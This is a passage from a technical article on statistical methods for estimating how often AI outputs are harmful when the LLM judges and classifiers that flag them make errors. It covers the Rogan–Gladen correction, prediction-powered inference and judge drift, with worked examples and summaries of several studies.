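| r/sex | 3.00% | 2.06% | 41% | 3,556 | 2,477 |
| r/legaladvice | 1.50% | 7.65% | 84% | 7,591 | 5,027 |

The low figures are more informative than the high ones. Even if every comment removed by r/politics moderators was a personal attack, they removed only about a tenth of the attacks. The 84% recall for r/legaladvice could be far too high, because its moderators remove many comments for being off topic. If only a tenth of the removed comments were attacks, recall would be about 34%.

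The published intervals also look much too narrow. The estimate for r/legaladvice corresponds to six attacks among 400 labelled comments, yet its interval for recall is only 81% to 86%. Treating the 400 labels as a simple random sample gives an interval of about 70% to 92%, without allowing for wrongly counted removals, and stratification would narrow this only slightly. The method is sound, but 400 labels are too few to support the claimed precision. Even 20% precision would require 5,027 labels by the paper's own calculation.

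*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) has since introduced standard templates for the reports the law requires. Very large platforms first had to use them for reports covering July to December 2025. The templates include a section on automated moderation and "indicators of accuracy".

### Rare conversations with ChatGPT

Some harms are much rarer. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports possible signs of psychosis or mania in about 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages. About 0.15% of weekly users have conversations that include explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and another 0.15% show potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, though the groups overlap. These figures describe users' conversations, not harmful outputs, but the measurement problem is the same.

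OpenAI warns that small differences in method can change such figures a lot. At a rate of 0.01%, estimating prevalence to within 20% from a random sample would take about 960,000 labelled messages. A detector makes the search manageable, but if it wrongly flagged one message in 10,000, its false alarms alone would produce a reported rate of 0.01%. OpenAI says it has to accept some false positives to get useful recall. It didn't publish the detector's recall or explain how it sampled the conversations, so outsiders can't tell whether the true rates are higher or lower than reported.

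The announcement also reports that clinicians agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time, but this doesn't validate the prevalence estimates, because the clinicians were judging whether ChatGPT's responses were desirable, not whether the detector had found the right conversations.

### Searching with a second detector

A team can find some missed harms with little effort by running a second detector or a keyword search over the unflagged outputs. Suppose a second judge catches 120 of the 200 harmful outputs in the example, including 110 that the first judge also caught. Once people confirm the other ten, the team knows that the first judge missed at least ten harms, so its recall is at most 160/170, or 94%. The search doesn't give a lower limit on recall, because both judges may have missed the same outputs.

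The overlap between two judges' hits can also show which judge has the higher recall. Petegrosso, Baderdinni and colleagues (2022), in *AB/BA analysis*, compared detectors at Amazon that listen for a spoken keyword. To protect privacy, the devices record only when the detector triggers, so nobody can sample the misses. The researchers randomly assigned users to one of two detectors, then ran each detector on the recordings the other had collected. In the harm example, the second judge catches 110 of the first judge's 160 hits (69%), and the first catches 110 of the second's 120 (92%). Dividing 69% by 92% gives 0.75, the ratio of the second judge's recall to the first's. The total number of harmful outputs cancels out, so the ratio would be the same with 400 as with 200, and it can't show whether either judge's recall is high.

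The Amazon study also found that an old test set can understate a new detector's advantage. On recordings collected by current or older detectors, the new detector's recall was only 3% higher than the old one's, but the cross-comparison showed a 16% improvement. A set of harmful outputs collected by an existing judge would probably understate its replacement's advantage in the same way.

The total number of harms can also be estimated from the overlap between the two judges, but the estimate will be too low if both tend to miss the same harms. Ecologists use this method to estimate animal populations by marking the animals they catch and then counting the marked ones in a second catch. The method assumes that the judges miss harms independently, whereas both are likely to miss the subtle ones. In the example, the first judge caught 110 of the 120 harms that the second one found, which suggests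 that its recall is 92% and that it missed about 15 harms. Its true recall is 80%, and it missed 40.

A second judge is more useful for dividing the outputs into strata. Among the outputs the first judge passed, the team can label all those the second judge flags and a random sample of the rest. If the second judge flags 100 of these outputs and ten are harmful, labelling all 100 leaves 400 of the 500 labels for the other 9,250 outputs, which include 30 missed harms. The standard error of the estimated number of missed harms is then about 26, hardly better than the 27 from a single random sample, because neither judge flagged most of the missed harms.

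## How can the true harm rate be estimated from a judge that errs?

A team that knows how often its judge errs can work back from the share of outputs the judge flags to the share that are harmful. The starting point is the equation for apparent prevalence:

apparent prevalence = (1 − specificity) + J × prevalence.

Solving it for prevalence gives the Rogan–Gladen correction:

prevalence = (apparent prevalence + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1).

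For the example judge, which flags 6.5% of outputs, the estimated harm rate is (0.065 + 0.95 − 1) / 0.75 = 2%. The judge flagged 650 of 10,000 outputs, 150 more than the 500 it would flag if all were harmless. Each harmful output adds 0.75 flags on average, so the extra flags correspond to 150 / 0.75 = 200 harmful outputs.

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the formula in 1978 for epidemiologists, who often estimate how common a disease is from a screening test that makes mistakes. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to language-model judges. These judges mark answers as correct or incorrect instead of harmful or harmless, but the algebra is the same.

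When harm is rare, the estimate depends much more on specificity than on recall. The table shows how the estimate in the example changes if the team gets one of the two error rates slightly wrong.

| Assumed recall | Assumed specificity | Corrected harm rate |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.80 | 0.95 | 2.0% |
| 0.70 | 0.95 | 2.3% |
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 1.8% |
| 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.7% |
| 0.80 | 0.96 | 3.3% |

A ten-point error in recall changes the estimated harm rate by about a tenth, while a one-point error in specificity changes it by about two thirds. The team has to estimate both recall and specificity from a validation set, so it needs to know how much the uncertainty in those estimates affects the harm rate.

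### An interval for the corrected rate

Suppose a team draws another 1,000 outputs at random from the same traffic as the 10,000 and has both people and the judge label them.

| | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmful by reference label | 19 | 5 | 24 |
| Harmless by reference label | 56 | 920 | 976 |
| Total | 75 | 925 | 1,000 |

The estimated recall is 19/24 = 0.79 and the estimated specificity is 920/976 = 0.943, both close to the true values. But the corrected harm rate is (0.065 + 0.943 − 1) / 0.734 = 1.0%, half the true rate, because the sample happened to contain a few more false alarms than expected.

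An ordinary 95% interval for the judge's harm rate runs from 6.0% to 7.0%. It covers only the luck of which 10,000 outputs the judge saw, and it is nowhere near 2%. An interval for the corrected rate has to include the uncertainty in recall and specificity as well. Lee and colleagues use this approximation:

standard error = (1/J) × √[ A(1 − A)/n + (1 − π)² × S(1 − S)/m₀ + π² × R(1 − R)/m₁ ].

Here A is the apparent prevalence among n judged outputs, π is the corrected prevalence, S is the specificity estimated from m₀ harmless validation outputs, and R is the recall estimated from m₁ harmful ones. The three terms under the root come from the judged outputs, the specificity estimate and the recall estimate. Dividing the root by J makes the result larger, and very large when the judge is close to guessing.

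With the true values and a validation set of 100 harmful and 100 harmless outputs, the standard error is 2.9 percentage points, which is more than the harm rate itself. The specificity term accounts for 99% of the variance, so running the judge on a million more outputs would barely reduce the error. Almost a quarter of such validation sets would contain at least seven false alarms, which would make the corrected harm rate negative. Researchers usually replace a negative estimate with zero, which is reasonable for a single result but makes the estimates too high on average.

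For small samples, Lee and colleagues follow a 2014 method by Zsolt Lang and Jenő Reiczigel. They add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the counts used to estimate recall, and do the same for specificity. They also add about two of each to the judged outputs, shift the centre of the interval slightly, and cut the interval off at 0% and 100%. For the 1,000 labelled outputs above, the method gives an interval from 0% to 3.1%, which includes the true rate.

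Lee and colleagues tested the interval in simulations with a judge whose recall was 0.9 and whose specificity was 0.7. Each simulation had 1,000 judged answers and 200 validation answers, half of them correct. They ran 10,000 simulations at each of 21 true accuracies from 0% to 100%. Intervals around the judge's uncorrected rate almost never contained the true accuracy, except at a few accuracies where the two kinds of error cancelled. The corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time at every accuracy.

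Such intervals can be correct but too wide to be informative. When the true rate in this simulation is 5%, the formula gives a standard error of 7.7 points, so a typical interval would stretch from zero to about 20%. The same paper also uses real votes from Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two anonymous answers. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and a tenth of the votes as the validation set, the corrected intervals for six models' win rates contained the true value in 95% to 99% of 100 random splits, but they were 18 to 27 points wide.

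The standard error formula also assumes that the outputs are independent. Several replies to the same prompt usually resemble each other, so 10,000 replies to 500 prompts carry less information than 10,000 replies to different prompts. A bootstrap, which imitates repeated sampling by drawing again from the data, can allow for this:

1. Draw 500 prompts at random with replacement and collect all the judge's verdicts for them.
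2. Draw a new recall and a new specificity by resampling the validation set.
3. Apply the Rogan–Gladen formula to the new figures.
4. Repeat thousands of times and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

If the validation set also has several outputs per prompt, the second step should resample whole prompts too.

### An application to peer review

Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) used this kind of bootstrap in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, a study of peer review rather than harm. They asked how often two reviewers of a scientific paper make the same criticism, and whether AI reviewers repeat each other more than human reviewers do. The reviews of 82 papers contained about 65,000 pairs of criticisms, too many for people to compare, so GPT-5.4 judged whether the criticisms in each pair were similar.

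The researchers checked GPT-5.4 against human labels on 164 pairs. It recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs, a recall of 0.871, and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, a specificity of 0.968. They used these two rates to correct the shares of similar pairs. To compute the intervals, they resampled whole papers 10,000 times and drew a new recall and specificity each time.

| Pairs of criticisms from | Judged similar | Corrected | 95% interval |
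|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Two human reviewers | 6.0% | 3.4% | 0.0% to 7.7% |
| A human and an AI reviewer | 7.5% | 5.1% | 0.3% to 9.0% |
| Two different AI reviewers | 20.7% | 20.9% | 16.2% to 25.4% |

The correction nearly halves the figure for human reviewers because, when the true rate is low, false alarms make up about half of this judge's "similar" verdicts. It hardly changes the figure for AI reviewers because, at a true rate near 20%, the judge's misses and false alarms almost cancel out.

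Kim and colleagues conclude that AI reviewers overlap with each other roughly six times as much as human reviewers do. The evidence that they overlap more is strong, since the two intervals are far apart, but the factor of six is much less certain. It was about 3.5 before correcting for the judge's errors, and the corrected figure for human reviewers depends on a false positive rate estimated from three mistakes in 94 pairs, with a 95% interval of about 1% to 9%. If the true rate were 6%, false positives could explain every human pair that GPT-5.4 called similar. The correction also assumes that the judge makes mistakes equally often on pairs from two human reviewers, but none of the 164 validation pairs were of this kind. The researchers call this assumption plausible but untested.

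### Prediction-powered inference

The Rogan–Gladen correction uses the 1,000 human labels only to measure the judge's errors. But those outputs are a random sample, so the labels are also a direct estimate of the harm rate: 24 in 1,000, or 2.4%. Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, starts from this direct estimate and uses the judge to improve it:

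estimate = human harm rate in the sample + λ × (judge's rate on the large set − judge's rate in the sample).

The judge flagged 7.5% of the sample but 6.5% of the large set, which suggests that the sample contains slightly more harm than usual. The original method sets λ to 1 and subtracts the entire difference, giving 2.4% − 1.0% = 1.4%. Equivalently, it subtracts the judge's average error in the sample, 7.5% − 2.4% = 5.1%, from the judge's 6.5%. The method needs no separate estimates of recall and specificity.

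Subtracting the entire difference overcorrects here. The sample has ten more flags than expected from the large set, but most flags are false alarms. In the sample, 25.3% of flagged outputs and 0.5% of passed outputs are harmful, so each extra flag raises the expected number of harmful outputs by about 0.25.

The tuned version, known as PPI++, chooses λ to make the variance as small as possible. With n judged outputs and m labelled ones,

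λ = n/(n + m) × covariance of human and judge labels / variance of judge labels.

For yes-or-no labels, the covariance divided by the variance equals the difference between the two harmful shares, 25.3% − 0.5% = 24.8%. The factor n/(n + m) reduces λ a little because the judge's rate on the large set is also an estimate. Here the factor is 10/11, so λ is 0.225 and the tuned estimate is 2.4% − 0.2% = 2.2%. λ would be close to 1 with a perfect judge and a very large judged set, and close to 0 with a judge that guesses, so a poor judge can't make the estimate much worse.

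Both versions require the labelled outputs to be a random sample from the same population as the judged ones. Suppose the team had instead validated its judge on a balanced set, as many papers do, with 500 harmful and 500 harmless outputs. The human harm rate in that set is 50%, and the example judge flags 42.5% of it. The original method would estimate a harm rate of 50% + (6.5% − 42.5%) = 14%, and the tuned version about 25%. The Rogan–Gladen correction would still give 2% on average, because recall and specificity don't depend on how many harmful outputs the team collected.

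Lee and colleagues simulated a judged set with a true harm rate of 50% and validation sets with rates from 25% to 75%. Prediction-powered inference was biased whenever the two rates differed, but the Rogan–Gladen correction was not. The simulations held the judge's recall and specificity constant, which the correction requires. A team that oversampled some outputs with known probabilities, for example by labelling more of the flagged ones, can still use prediction-powered inference if it weights the labels. It can't do this with harmful outputs collected from another source.

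### The efficient estimator

If the labels do come from a random sample, the Rogan–Gladen correction is a poor choice. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that even the original version of prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance in large samples, unless the judge is perfect. They also derive an estimator with the smallest variance that any well-behaved method can reach in this setting. It divides the harm rate into two parts:

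prevalence = share flagged × precision + share passed × harmful share of passed outputs.

The team uses the human labels to estimate the harmful share of flagged outputs (the precision) and of passed outputs. The judge flagged 725 of all 11,000 outputs, or 6.6%, so the efficient estimator gives a harm rate of 6.6% × 25.3% + 93.4% × 0.54% = 2.2%. Tuned prediction-powered inference gives the same result. For yes-or-no verdicts, the two methods agree in large samples, and so does maximum likelihood, which finds the harm rate, recall and specificity that make all the data most probable. The efficient estimator is also a form of post-stratification, the method Liu used at YouTube, with the judge's verdicts as the strata.

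The table compares the methods for the example judge, with 1,000 random labels, 10,000 judged outputs and a true harm rate of 2%. The standard errors come from the large-sample formulas.

| Method | Estimate from the sample above | Standard error over repeated samples |
|---|---:|---:|
| Human labels alone | 2.4% | 0.44 points |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 1.0% | 1.00 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, original | 1.4% | 0.76 points |
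| Prediction-powered inference, tuned | 2.2% | 0.40 points |
| Efficient estimator | 2.2% | 0.40 points |

With this judge and harm rate, the Rogan–Gladen correction and the original version of prediction-powered inference do worse than the human labels alone, while the tuned and efficient methods do slightly better. For the sample above, the 95% interval from the tuned and efficient methods runs from about 1.5% to 3.2%, compared with 0% to 3.1% for the Rogan–Gladen correction.

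Chen and colleagues found the same order in simulations where humans labelled 20, 100 or 200 of 2,000 outputs. True harm rates ranged from 10% to 90%, and the judges' recall and specificity were between 0.6 and 0.8. The intervals from the tuned and efficient methods were typically 35% to 55% narrower than those from the original prediction-powered inference. When recall and specificity were both 0.6, the Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as the efficient ones, because dividing by a J of 0.2 multiplies every error by five. With 20 labels, the Rogan–Gladen estimate was also noticeably biased. At a harm rate of 2%, which the simulations didn't include, two thirds of samples of 20 would contain no harmful output, making it impossible to estimate recall from them.

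They also used real Chatbot Arena votes on matches between Claude Opus 4 and three other models. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 were the judges, and a random tenth of the votes served as human labels. Both judges often disagreed with the voters, and J ranged from 0.14 to 0.46. The table gives the average width of the 90% intervals over 1,000 random splits.

| Method | Interval width |
|---|---:|
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 76 to 96 points |
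| Prediction-powered inference, original | 35 to 44 points |
| Tuned, efficient and maximum likelihood | 27 to 30 points |

The Rogan–Gladen intervals always contained the true win rate, but this was almost guaranteed because they covered most of the range from 0% to 100%. The narrower intervals aren't impressive either, because the human votes in the labelled tenth (between 41 and 49) give an interval about 23 to 26 points wide on their own, using the ordinary formula for a percentage. The experiment is good evidence about which correction to choose, but it doesn't show that using these judges improved on the human votes alone.

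The two papers give different advice mainly because they assume different validation sets. Lee and colleagues expect a team to collect its labels in advance and reuse them on new test sets with different true rates. Those labels contain no information about the new rate, so using them only to measure the judge's errors loses nothing. Chen and colleagues assume that the team labels a random sample of the outputs whose harm rate it wants to estimate. A team studying a model's ordinary traffic can usually label a fresh random sample, and the tuned or efficient method is then the better choice.

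When the judge gives scores, the efficient estimator has a further advantage because it can use a separate average for each score, or a smooth curve. Prediction-powered inference, even when tuned, treats the relation between the judge's score and the truth as a straight line. In a simulation where a three-level rating had a strongly curved relation to the true quality, Chen and colleagues got the narrowest intervals with the efficient estimator. Toxicity scores may well have a similarly curved relation to true harm, with almost no harm over most of the range and a steep rise near the top.

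### Why multiplying by precision is only half a correction

*A Coin Flip for Safety* used a simpler method for attack success rates, multiplying the judge's harm rate by its precision. For the example judge, this gives 1.6% instead of 2%, because it omits the second half of the formula behind the efficient estimator. That half covers harmful outputs that the judge passed, and would add 93.5% × 0.43% = 0.4%.

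Multiplying the judge's flag rate by its precision gives recall × prevalence, the share of all outputs that are both harmful and flagged. How far this falls below the true harm rate depends on recall, which can't be measured from labels for flagged outputs alone.

The 1.6% figure is still a useful lower bound on the harm rate, apart from sampling error. A team can complete the correction by dividing by recall (1.6% / 0.80 = 2%), or by auditing a sample of the outputs the judge passed and adding the harm found there. The precision must also be measured on the population whose harm rate is being estimated. The example judge's precision on a balanced validation set is 94%, and using that value would give an estimate of 6.1%, almost uncorrected.

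### Constraining the judge's error rates

The estimators above rely only on the data for information about the judge. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, try to reduce the estimation error further by using maximum likelihood with the judge's recall and false positive rate restricted to plausible ranges. The ranges are 75% credible intervals computed from the human labels, so they narrow as the number of labels grows.

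In the sample of 1,000, the measured false positive rate is 56/976 = 5.7%, and the allowed range is about 5.0% to 6.7%. Ordinary maximum likelihood also uses the large set, where the judge flagged a smaller share of outputs, and this lowers the estimated false positive rate to 5.03%. That is just inside the range, so the limits have no effect and the estimated harm rate stays at 2.2%. If the sample had contained 60 false alarms instead of 56, the lower limit would have been about 5.4%, above the ordinary maximum likelihood estimate of 5.1%. The method would then count more of the judge's flags as false alarms and give a slightly lower harm rate.

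If the team knew the example judge's recall and specificity exactly from outside evidence, the standard error would fall from 0.40 to 0.26 points. But wrong values would bias the estimate. By the approximation Shen and colleagues derive for fixed error rates, assuming a false positive rate one point too high would lower the estimated harm rate by about 0.8 points, while a one-point mistake in recall would change it by only about 0.02. More labels reduce the random error but don't completely remove this bias, so a wrong assumption matters relatively more in a large study. Using ranges taken from the labels reduces the risk, but the theory covers only fixed values, not ranges estimated from the same labels that the method then reuses.

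The measured gains were modest without stratification. Shen and colleagues used Llama 3.3 70B as the judge to estimate how often Alpaca-7B, an older open model, gave unsafe responses in SafeRLHF, a dataset with human safety labels. The constrained method's mean squared error was about 9% lower than that of the tuned and efficient methods, so its typical error was about 5% smaller. On Jigsaw's toxic comments, where the task was to estimate a classifier's error rate, the gain was also up to about 9%.

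Dividing the outputs into three groups by the judge's confidence and estimating the harm rate in each group separately helped more. On SafeRLHF, this reduced squared error by up to about 30% compared with the best competing method, which makes a typical error up to about 16% smaller. The gains were largest when human labels were scarce. Part of the benefit probably comes from the judge's confidence scores, which the methods without this grouping don't use.

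These results don't settle which method is best when harm is rare. In their main simulations, Shen and colleagues used true failure rates of 40% to 60%, and they warn that a sample with very few cases of one kind may give poor estimates of the judge's error rates. They compared squared errors but didn't test whether confidence intervals around the constrained estimate contain the true rate as often as they should. For now, the tuned or efficient estimate is therefore the safer choice for a published harm rate near 2%, provided the labelled cases are a random sample.

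## When does the correction make the estimate worse?

When a team corrects this month's harm rate using judge errors it measured last month, it assumes that the judge still errs at the same rates. Suppose the example judge's specificity has fallen from 0.95 to 0.94 because the model now writes in a slightly different style. If 2% of outputs are harmful, the judge flags 7.48% of all outputs. The team still uses 0.95 in the Rogan–Gladen formula, so its estimate is (0.0748 − 0.05) / 0.75 = 3.3%, which is too high but much closer to the true 2% than the uncorrected rate is.

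If specificity has instead risen to 0.97, the judge flags 4.5% and the corrected harm rate is −0.6%. The corrected rate is 2.6 points from the truth and the uncorrected rate is 2.5 points away, so the correction slightly increases the error even though the judge has improved.

### Negative estimates

The formula returns a harm rate between 0% and 100% only if the share of flagged outputs lies between the judge's false positive rate and its recall, here 5% and 80%. A lower share gives a negative estimate, and a higher one gives an estimate above 100% (Flor, Weiß and colleagues, 2020, *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification*). Researchers usually truncate such estimates to 0% or 100%.

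Truncating the −0.6% to 0% brings it closer to the true 2%, but hides a sign that the assumed error rates may be wrong. The judge flagged 454 of 10,000 outputs, when at a specificity of 0.95 it should flag about 500 even if none were harmful. A published "0%" looks like a finding that the model is safe. An online calculator from Ausvet, a veterinary epidemiology company, prints "<0" instead because such a result is inconsistent with the assumed error rates. A negative estimate can still arise by chance if the validation set is small, and a positive estimate can be wrong but look plausible, as the 3.3% does.

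Flor and colleagues recommend a Bayesian estimate, which starts from probability distributions for prevalence, recall and specificity and always falls between 0% and 100%. In nearly a million simulated data sets, its errors were slightly smaller than those of the Rogan–Gladen estimate. The Bayesian and Lang–Reiczigel intervals contained the true prevalence about as often as they should, while older intervals did so too rarely. But each simulated test had the same true error rates in validation and in use, so the simulations don't show how well the methods work when a judge's error rates have changed. In that case, a Bayesian estimate could be a small positive number that hides the conflict, just as truncation does.

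### Weak judges

The correction divides by Youden's J, so it magnifies any error when J is small. In the table, specificity stays at 0.95 and prevalence at 2% while recall falls. The last column assumes 10,000 judged outputs and a validation set of 100 harmful and 100 harmless outputs.

| Recall | J | Error if specificity falls by one point | Standard error |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.80 | 0.75 | 1.3 points | 2.9 points |
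| 0.55 | 0.50 | 2.0 points | 4.3 points |
| 0.25 | 0.20 | 4.9 points | 11 points |
| 0.15 | 0.10 | 9.8 points | 21 points |

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports judges this weak. Two language models judged whether answers to exam questions were correct. On biology answers by Gemma 3 12B, J was only 0.09 for one judge and 0.18 for the other, and the Rogan–Gladen intervals for Gemma's accuracy covered most of the range from 0% to 100%. On mathematics answers by the same model, J was 0.40 and 0.64. Fiedler recommends reporting J with an interval and making a weaker claim when J is low, instead of looking for the estimator with the most favourable result. Tuned prediction-powered inference is less affected by a weak judge because it gives that judge little weight.

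More validation labels help, and the number needed depends on J. Lee and colleagues prove that, for a judge whose recall and specificity both equal q, the corrected estimate has less bias than the raw one once the validation set has more than roughly 2q/(2q − 1)² labels. That threshold is about 3 labels if q is 0.9, 30 if it is 0.6 and 2,550 if it is 0.51. The result covers only bias, and an estimate with little bias can still be far from the true rate in any single evaluation.

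Mean squared error is the squared bias plus the variance, so it counts both problems. According to Fiedler, *A decision criterion for the application of the Rogan-Gladen estimator in prevalence studies* (Greiner, 2003) showed that the corrected estimate can have a larger mean squared error than the raw one. At a prevalence of 20%, for example, the example judge's misses and false alarms cancel, so the raw rate is typically off by 0.4 points, all from sampling error. The corrected rate is typically off by 2.6 points if the validation set has 200 labels. With that validation set, the raw rate has the smaller mean squared error at any prevalence between about 9% and 30%. With 2,000 labels, the range shrinks to about 16.5% to 23.5%.

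A team can't easily exploit this, because it would already need to know that the true rate was in the favourable range. If the true rate is 2%, the raw rate is off by 4.5 percentage points and the corrected rate is typically off by 2.9.

### What has to stay the same

Reusing a validation set means applying some property of the judge, measured on old outputs, to new ones, and there are two common choices. The Rogan–Gladen correction reuses the judge's recall and specificity. The efficient estimator, if a team reuses its old labels, reuses the shares of flagged and passed outputs that are harmful, which are 24.6% and 0.43% for the example judge.

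Suppose the example judge flagged 6.5% of outputs when the team validated it and now flags 12.5%. Users may have found a way to get the same kinds of harmful reply more often. Harm is then more common, but the judge is as likely to flag each kind of output as before, so recall and specificity stay the same. The Rogan–Gladen correction gives the correct rate, (0.125 − 0.05) / 0.75 = 10%. Reusing the shares of flagged and unflagged outputs that were harmful at validation would give 12.5% × 24.6% + 87.5% × 0.43% = 3.5%, which is far too low because a flag is more likely to be correct when harm is more common.

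The other possibility is that more users are asking for violent fiction. The judge usually flags it, and about a quarter of it breaks the policy, as with the outputs the judge flagged before. The harmful shares then stay the same, so the 3.5% estimate is right. The Rogan–Gladen estimate of 10% is almost three times the true rate because recall and specificity have changed. The false positive rate has nearly doubled, from 5% to 9.8%, because violent fiction now makes up more of the harmless outputs.

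The judge's yes-or-no verdicts look identical in both cases, so no formula can choose between them.

Both assumptions can also fail together. Suppose that, in addition to the usual 2% of outputs that are harmful, another 2% are now harmful replies written in a code that the judge always marks as harmless. The judge then flags 6.4% of outputs, and both methods still estimate a harm rate of about 2%, half the true rate of 4%.

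### Calibrate-Extrapolate

Wu and Resnick (2024), in *Calibrate-Extrapolate*, study this choice for classifiers that return scores. In the "calibration" phase, they use human labels to estimate how scores and labels are related in a base dataset. In the "extrapolation" phase, they apply the classifier to a target dataset without new labels, assuming that either the distribution of scores within each class or the calibration curve has stayed constant. The first assumption corresponds to stable recall and specificity. The calibration curve gives the share of items at each score that belong to the class of interest.

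They tie the choice to whether the label shapes the text or the text determines the label. If the label comes first, as when a customer's opinion of a product shapes a review, the score distributions should be stable. If the text comes first and leads readers to apply the label, as with toxicity, a stable calibration curve is more plausible. Harm labels seem closer to toxicity. But stable human judgements don't guarantee a stable curve. If fiction and real threats both score 0.8, and threats become a larger part of the outputs with that score, the harmful share at 0.8 rises even though people judge each text as before.

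Wu and Resnick simulated base and target datasets of 20,000 items each, with up to 2,000 labels from the base dataset. They then tried both the right and the wrong assumption about each pair.

| What really stayed constant | Classifier | True share in target | Estimate from score distributions | Estimate from calibration curve |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Score distributions | Strong | 60.0% | 60.2% | 52.6% |
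| Score distributions | Weak | 60.0% | 60.5% | 23.9% |
| Calibration curve | Strong | 59.7% | 63.1% | 58.2% |
| Calibration curve | Weak | 33.4% | 98.0% | 33.3% |

The right assumption gave a good estimate even with a weak classifier. The wrong one gave errors of 3 to 7 points with a strong classifier and 36 to 65 points with a weak one. The two wrong estimates for the weak classifier err in opposite directions. Assuming stable score distributions exaggerates any change in the scores, because it again divides by a small number. Assuming a stable curve dampens changes and caps the estimate. With the example judge's harmful shares, the cap is 24.6%, even if every output is harmful.

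Wu and Resnick also used Perspective API to estimate how many comments on news stories were toxic on Reddit, Twitter and YouTube in each week of 2022. For human labels, they sampled about 1,150 comments per platform from August 2021, and five crowd workers voted on each comment that November. In May 2022, Perspective began scoring many comments much lower. Wu and Resnick fitted a calibration curve to the labelled comments for each version of Perspective. The estimates that assumed a stable curve changed little in May, while those that assumed stable score distributions dropped sharply.

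A sudden, lasting fall in toxicity on the day a classifier changed is unlikely, so they consider the stable curve more plausible for these data. This is reasonable evidence, though two versions of one classifier may share mistakes. The choice of assumption affected the results far more than sampling error did. It even determined whether Twitter or Reddit appeared more toxic in late 2022.

### A gate that reported nothing

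No correction can work if the judge's output is unrelated to the problem it is meant to detect. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an assistant that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. They measured defects of all kinds, such as wrong carts and ignored confirmations, and only a few concerned safety. In 100 test conversations, the system's automatic pass-or-fail gate reported no failures, but a human reviewer confirmed 23 distinct defects.

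When the apparent prevalence is zero, the Rogan–Gladen numerator is specificity minus one, so the estimate is zero or negative for any judge better than guessing. A gate that never fails an output, like the program that passes every output, has a J of zero.

In a set of 220 conversations, the language-model judge inside the system wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125, but the gate didn't use them. The gate failed a conversation only when the assistant crashed, gave no reply or broke a hard-coded rule. The zero is therefore weak evidence about what language models can detect. The team could instead have validated the judge's notes against human labels and corrected the rate at which the judge reported suspected bugs.

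For gates that do report some failures, Zhang and colleagues give the example of a gate that reports a defect rate of 10%. If its recall is about 0.2 and its specificity is between 0.95 and 1, the true rate is between 29% and 56%. The recall figure comes from one batch in which the gate caught 2 of 9 patterns, meaning defects that recur across conversations. But the formula needs recall for the same unit as the reported rate, such as single turns of a conversation. If a pattern affects 20 turns and the gate flags one of them, pattern-level recall is 100% and turn-level recall is 5%. Turn-level recall could also be higher than pattern-level recall if the gate catches the most common patterns.

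Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch and say they didn't measure specificity. They still conclude that any nonzero rate from a gate with low recall is an undercount. That goes too far, because a gate with a specificity of 0.90 could report a 10% defect rate when there were no defects.

### Checks that reveal a failure

The most direct check is to label a fresh random sample of the new outputs. In the example where the judge now flags 12.5%, a sample of 200 would contain about 20 harmful outputs if the true rate were 10% and about 7 if it were 3.5%, which is usually enough to distinguish the two explanations. Wu and Resnick suggest using such a sample to find which properties stayed stable, then relying on those properties for similar datasets. Small changes are much harder to detect. A false positive rate of 6% instead of 5% moves the example estimate by 1.3 points, but a team would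 need to label about 3,900 harmless outputs to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase.

Wu and Resnick propose a check that needs no new labels. It runs two independent classifiers on the same data and makes both estimates with each. If the classifiers' estimates agree under one assumption but not the other, the first assumption is more plausible. Agreement isn't proof, because both classifiers may fail on the same new kind of output.

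Evaluators should also break down error rates by type of output and by date. Rescoring the same labelled outputs every month reveals a change in the judge, like the one in Perspective, but detecting a change in the outputs requires fresh labels. *From Alarms to Probabilities* (2026), a study of fault detection in machines, illustrates how much error rates can differ between groups. Its human reviewers had a false positive rate of 58% on a test of hard cases, but the study assumes a rate of 5% to 10% for groups of mostly clear cases. It corrects each group separately, using a range of error rates instead of a single value.

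A harm judge's error rates can also be given as ranges. If the example judge's recall is between 0.70 and 0.90 and its specificity is between 0.93 and 0.97, a flagged share of 6.5% means a harm rate between 0% and 5.2%, before accounting for sampling error. If the team trusts only the lower limit on recall, the harm rate is at most 6.5% / 0.70 = 9.3%, whatever the specificity. These bounds are less precise than the single estimate of 2.0%, but they may be enough to show that a model meets a limit of 10%.

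A test that finds no cases can still put bounds on the prevalence, provided its recall is known to be well above zero. In a worked example from UC Davis, a test with a recall of roughly 0.5 and almost no false positives finds no cases among 100 subjects. The 95% interval for prevalence runs from 0.05% to 8.8%, though the lower limit comes only from the starting assumption that every prevalence is equally likely. The coffee brand's gate caught none of the 23 defects, so its recall could be zero, and the absence of flags puts no upper limit on the defect rate.

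## How many human labels can a judge save?

A fresh random sample of human labels is the safest basis for a harm rate, but people have to read every output in it. Tuned prediction-powered inference combines those labels with the judge's verdicts, so a team needs fewer labels for the same precision. With unlimited verdicts, the saving depends only on ρ, the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the reference labels:

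effective number of labels = human labels / (1 − ρ²).

The verdicts reduce the variance of the estimate by a fraction ρ². For yes-or-no labels, ρ is the Matthews correlation coefficient, and

ρ² = J² × prevalence × (1 − prevalence) / [apparent prevalence × (1 − apparent prevalence)].

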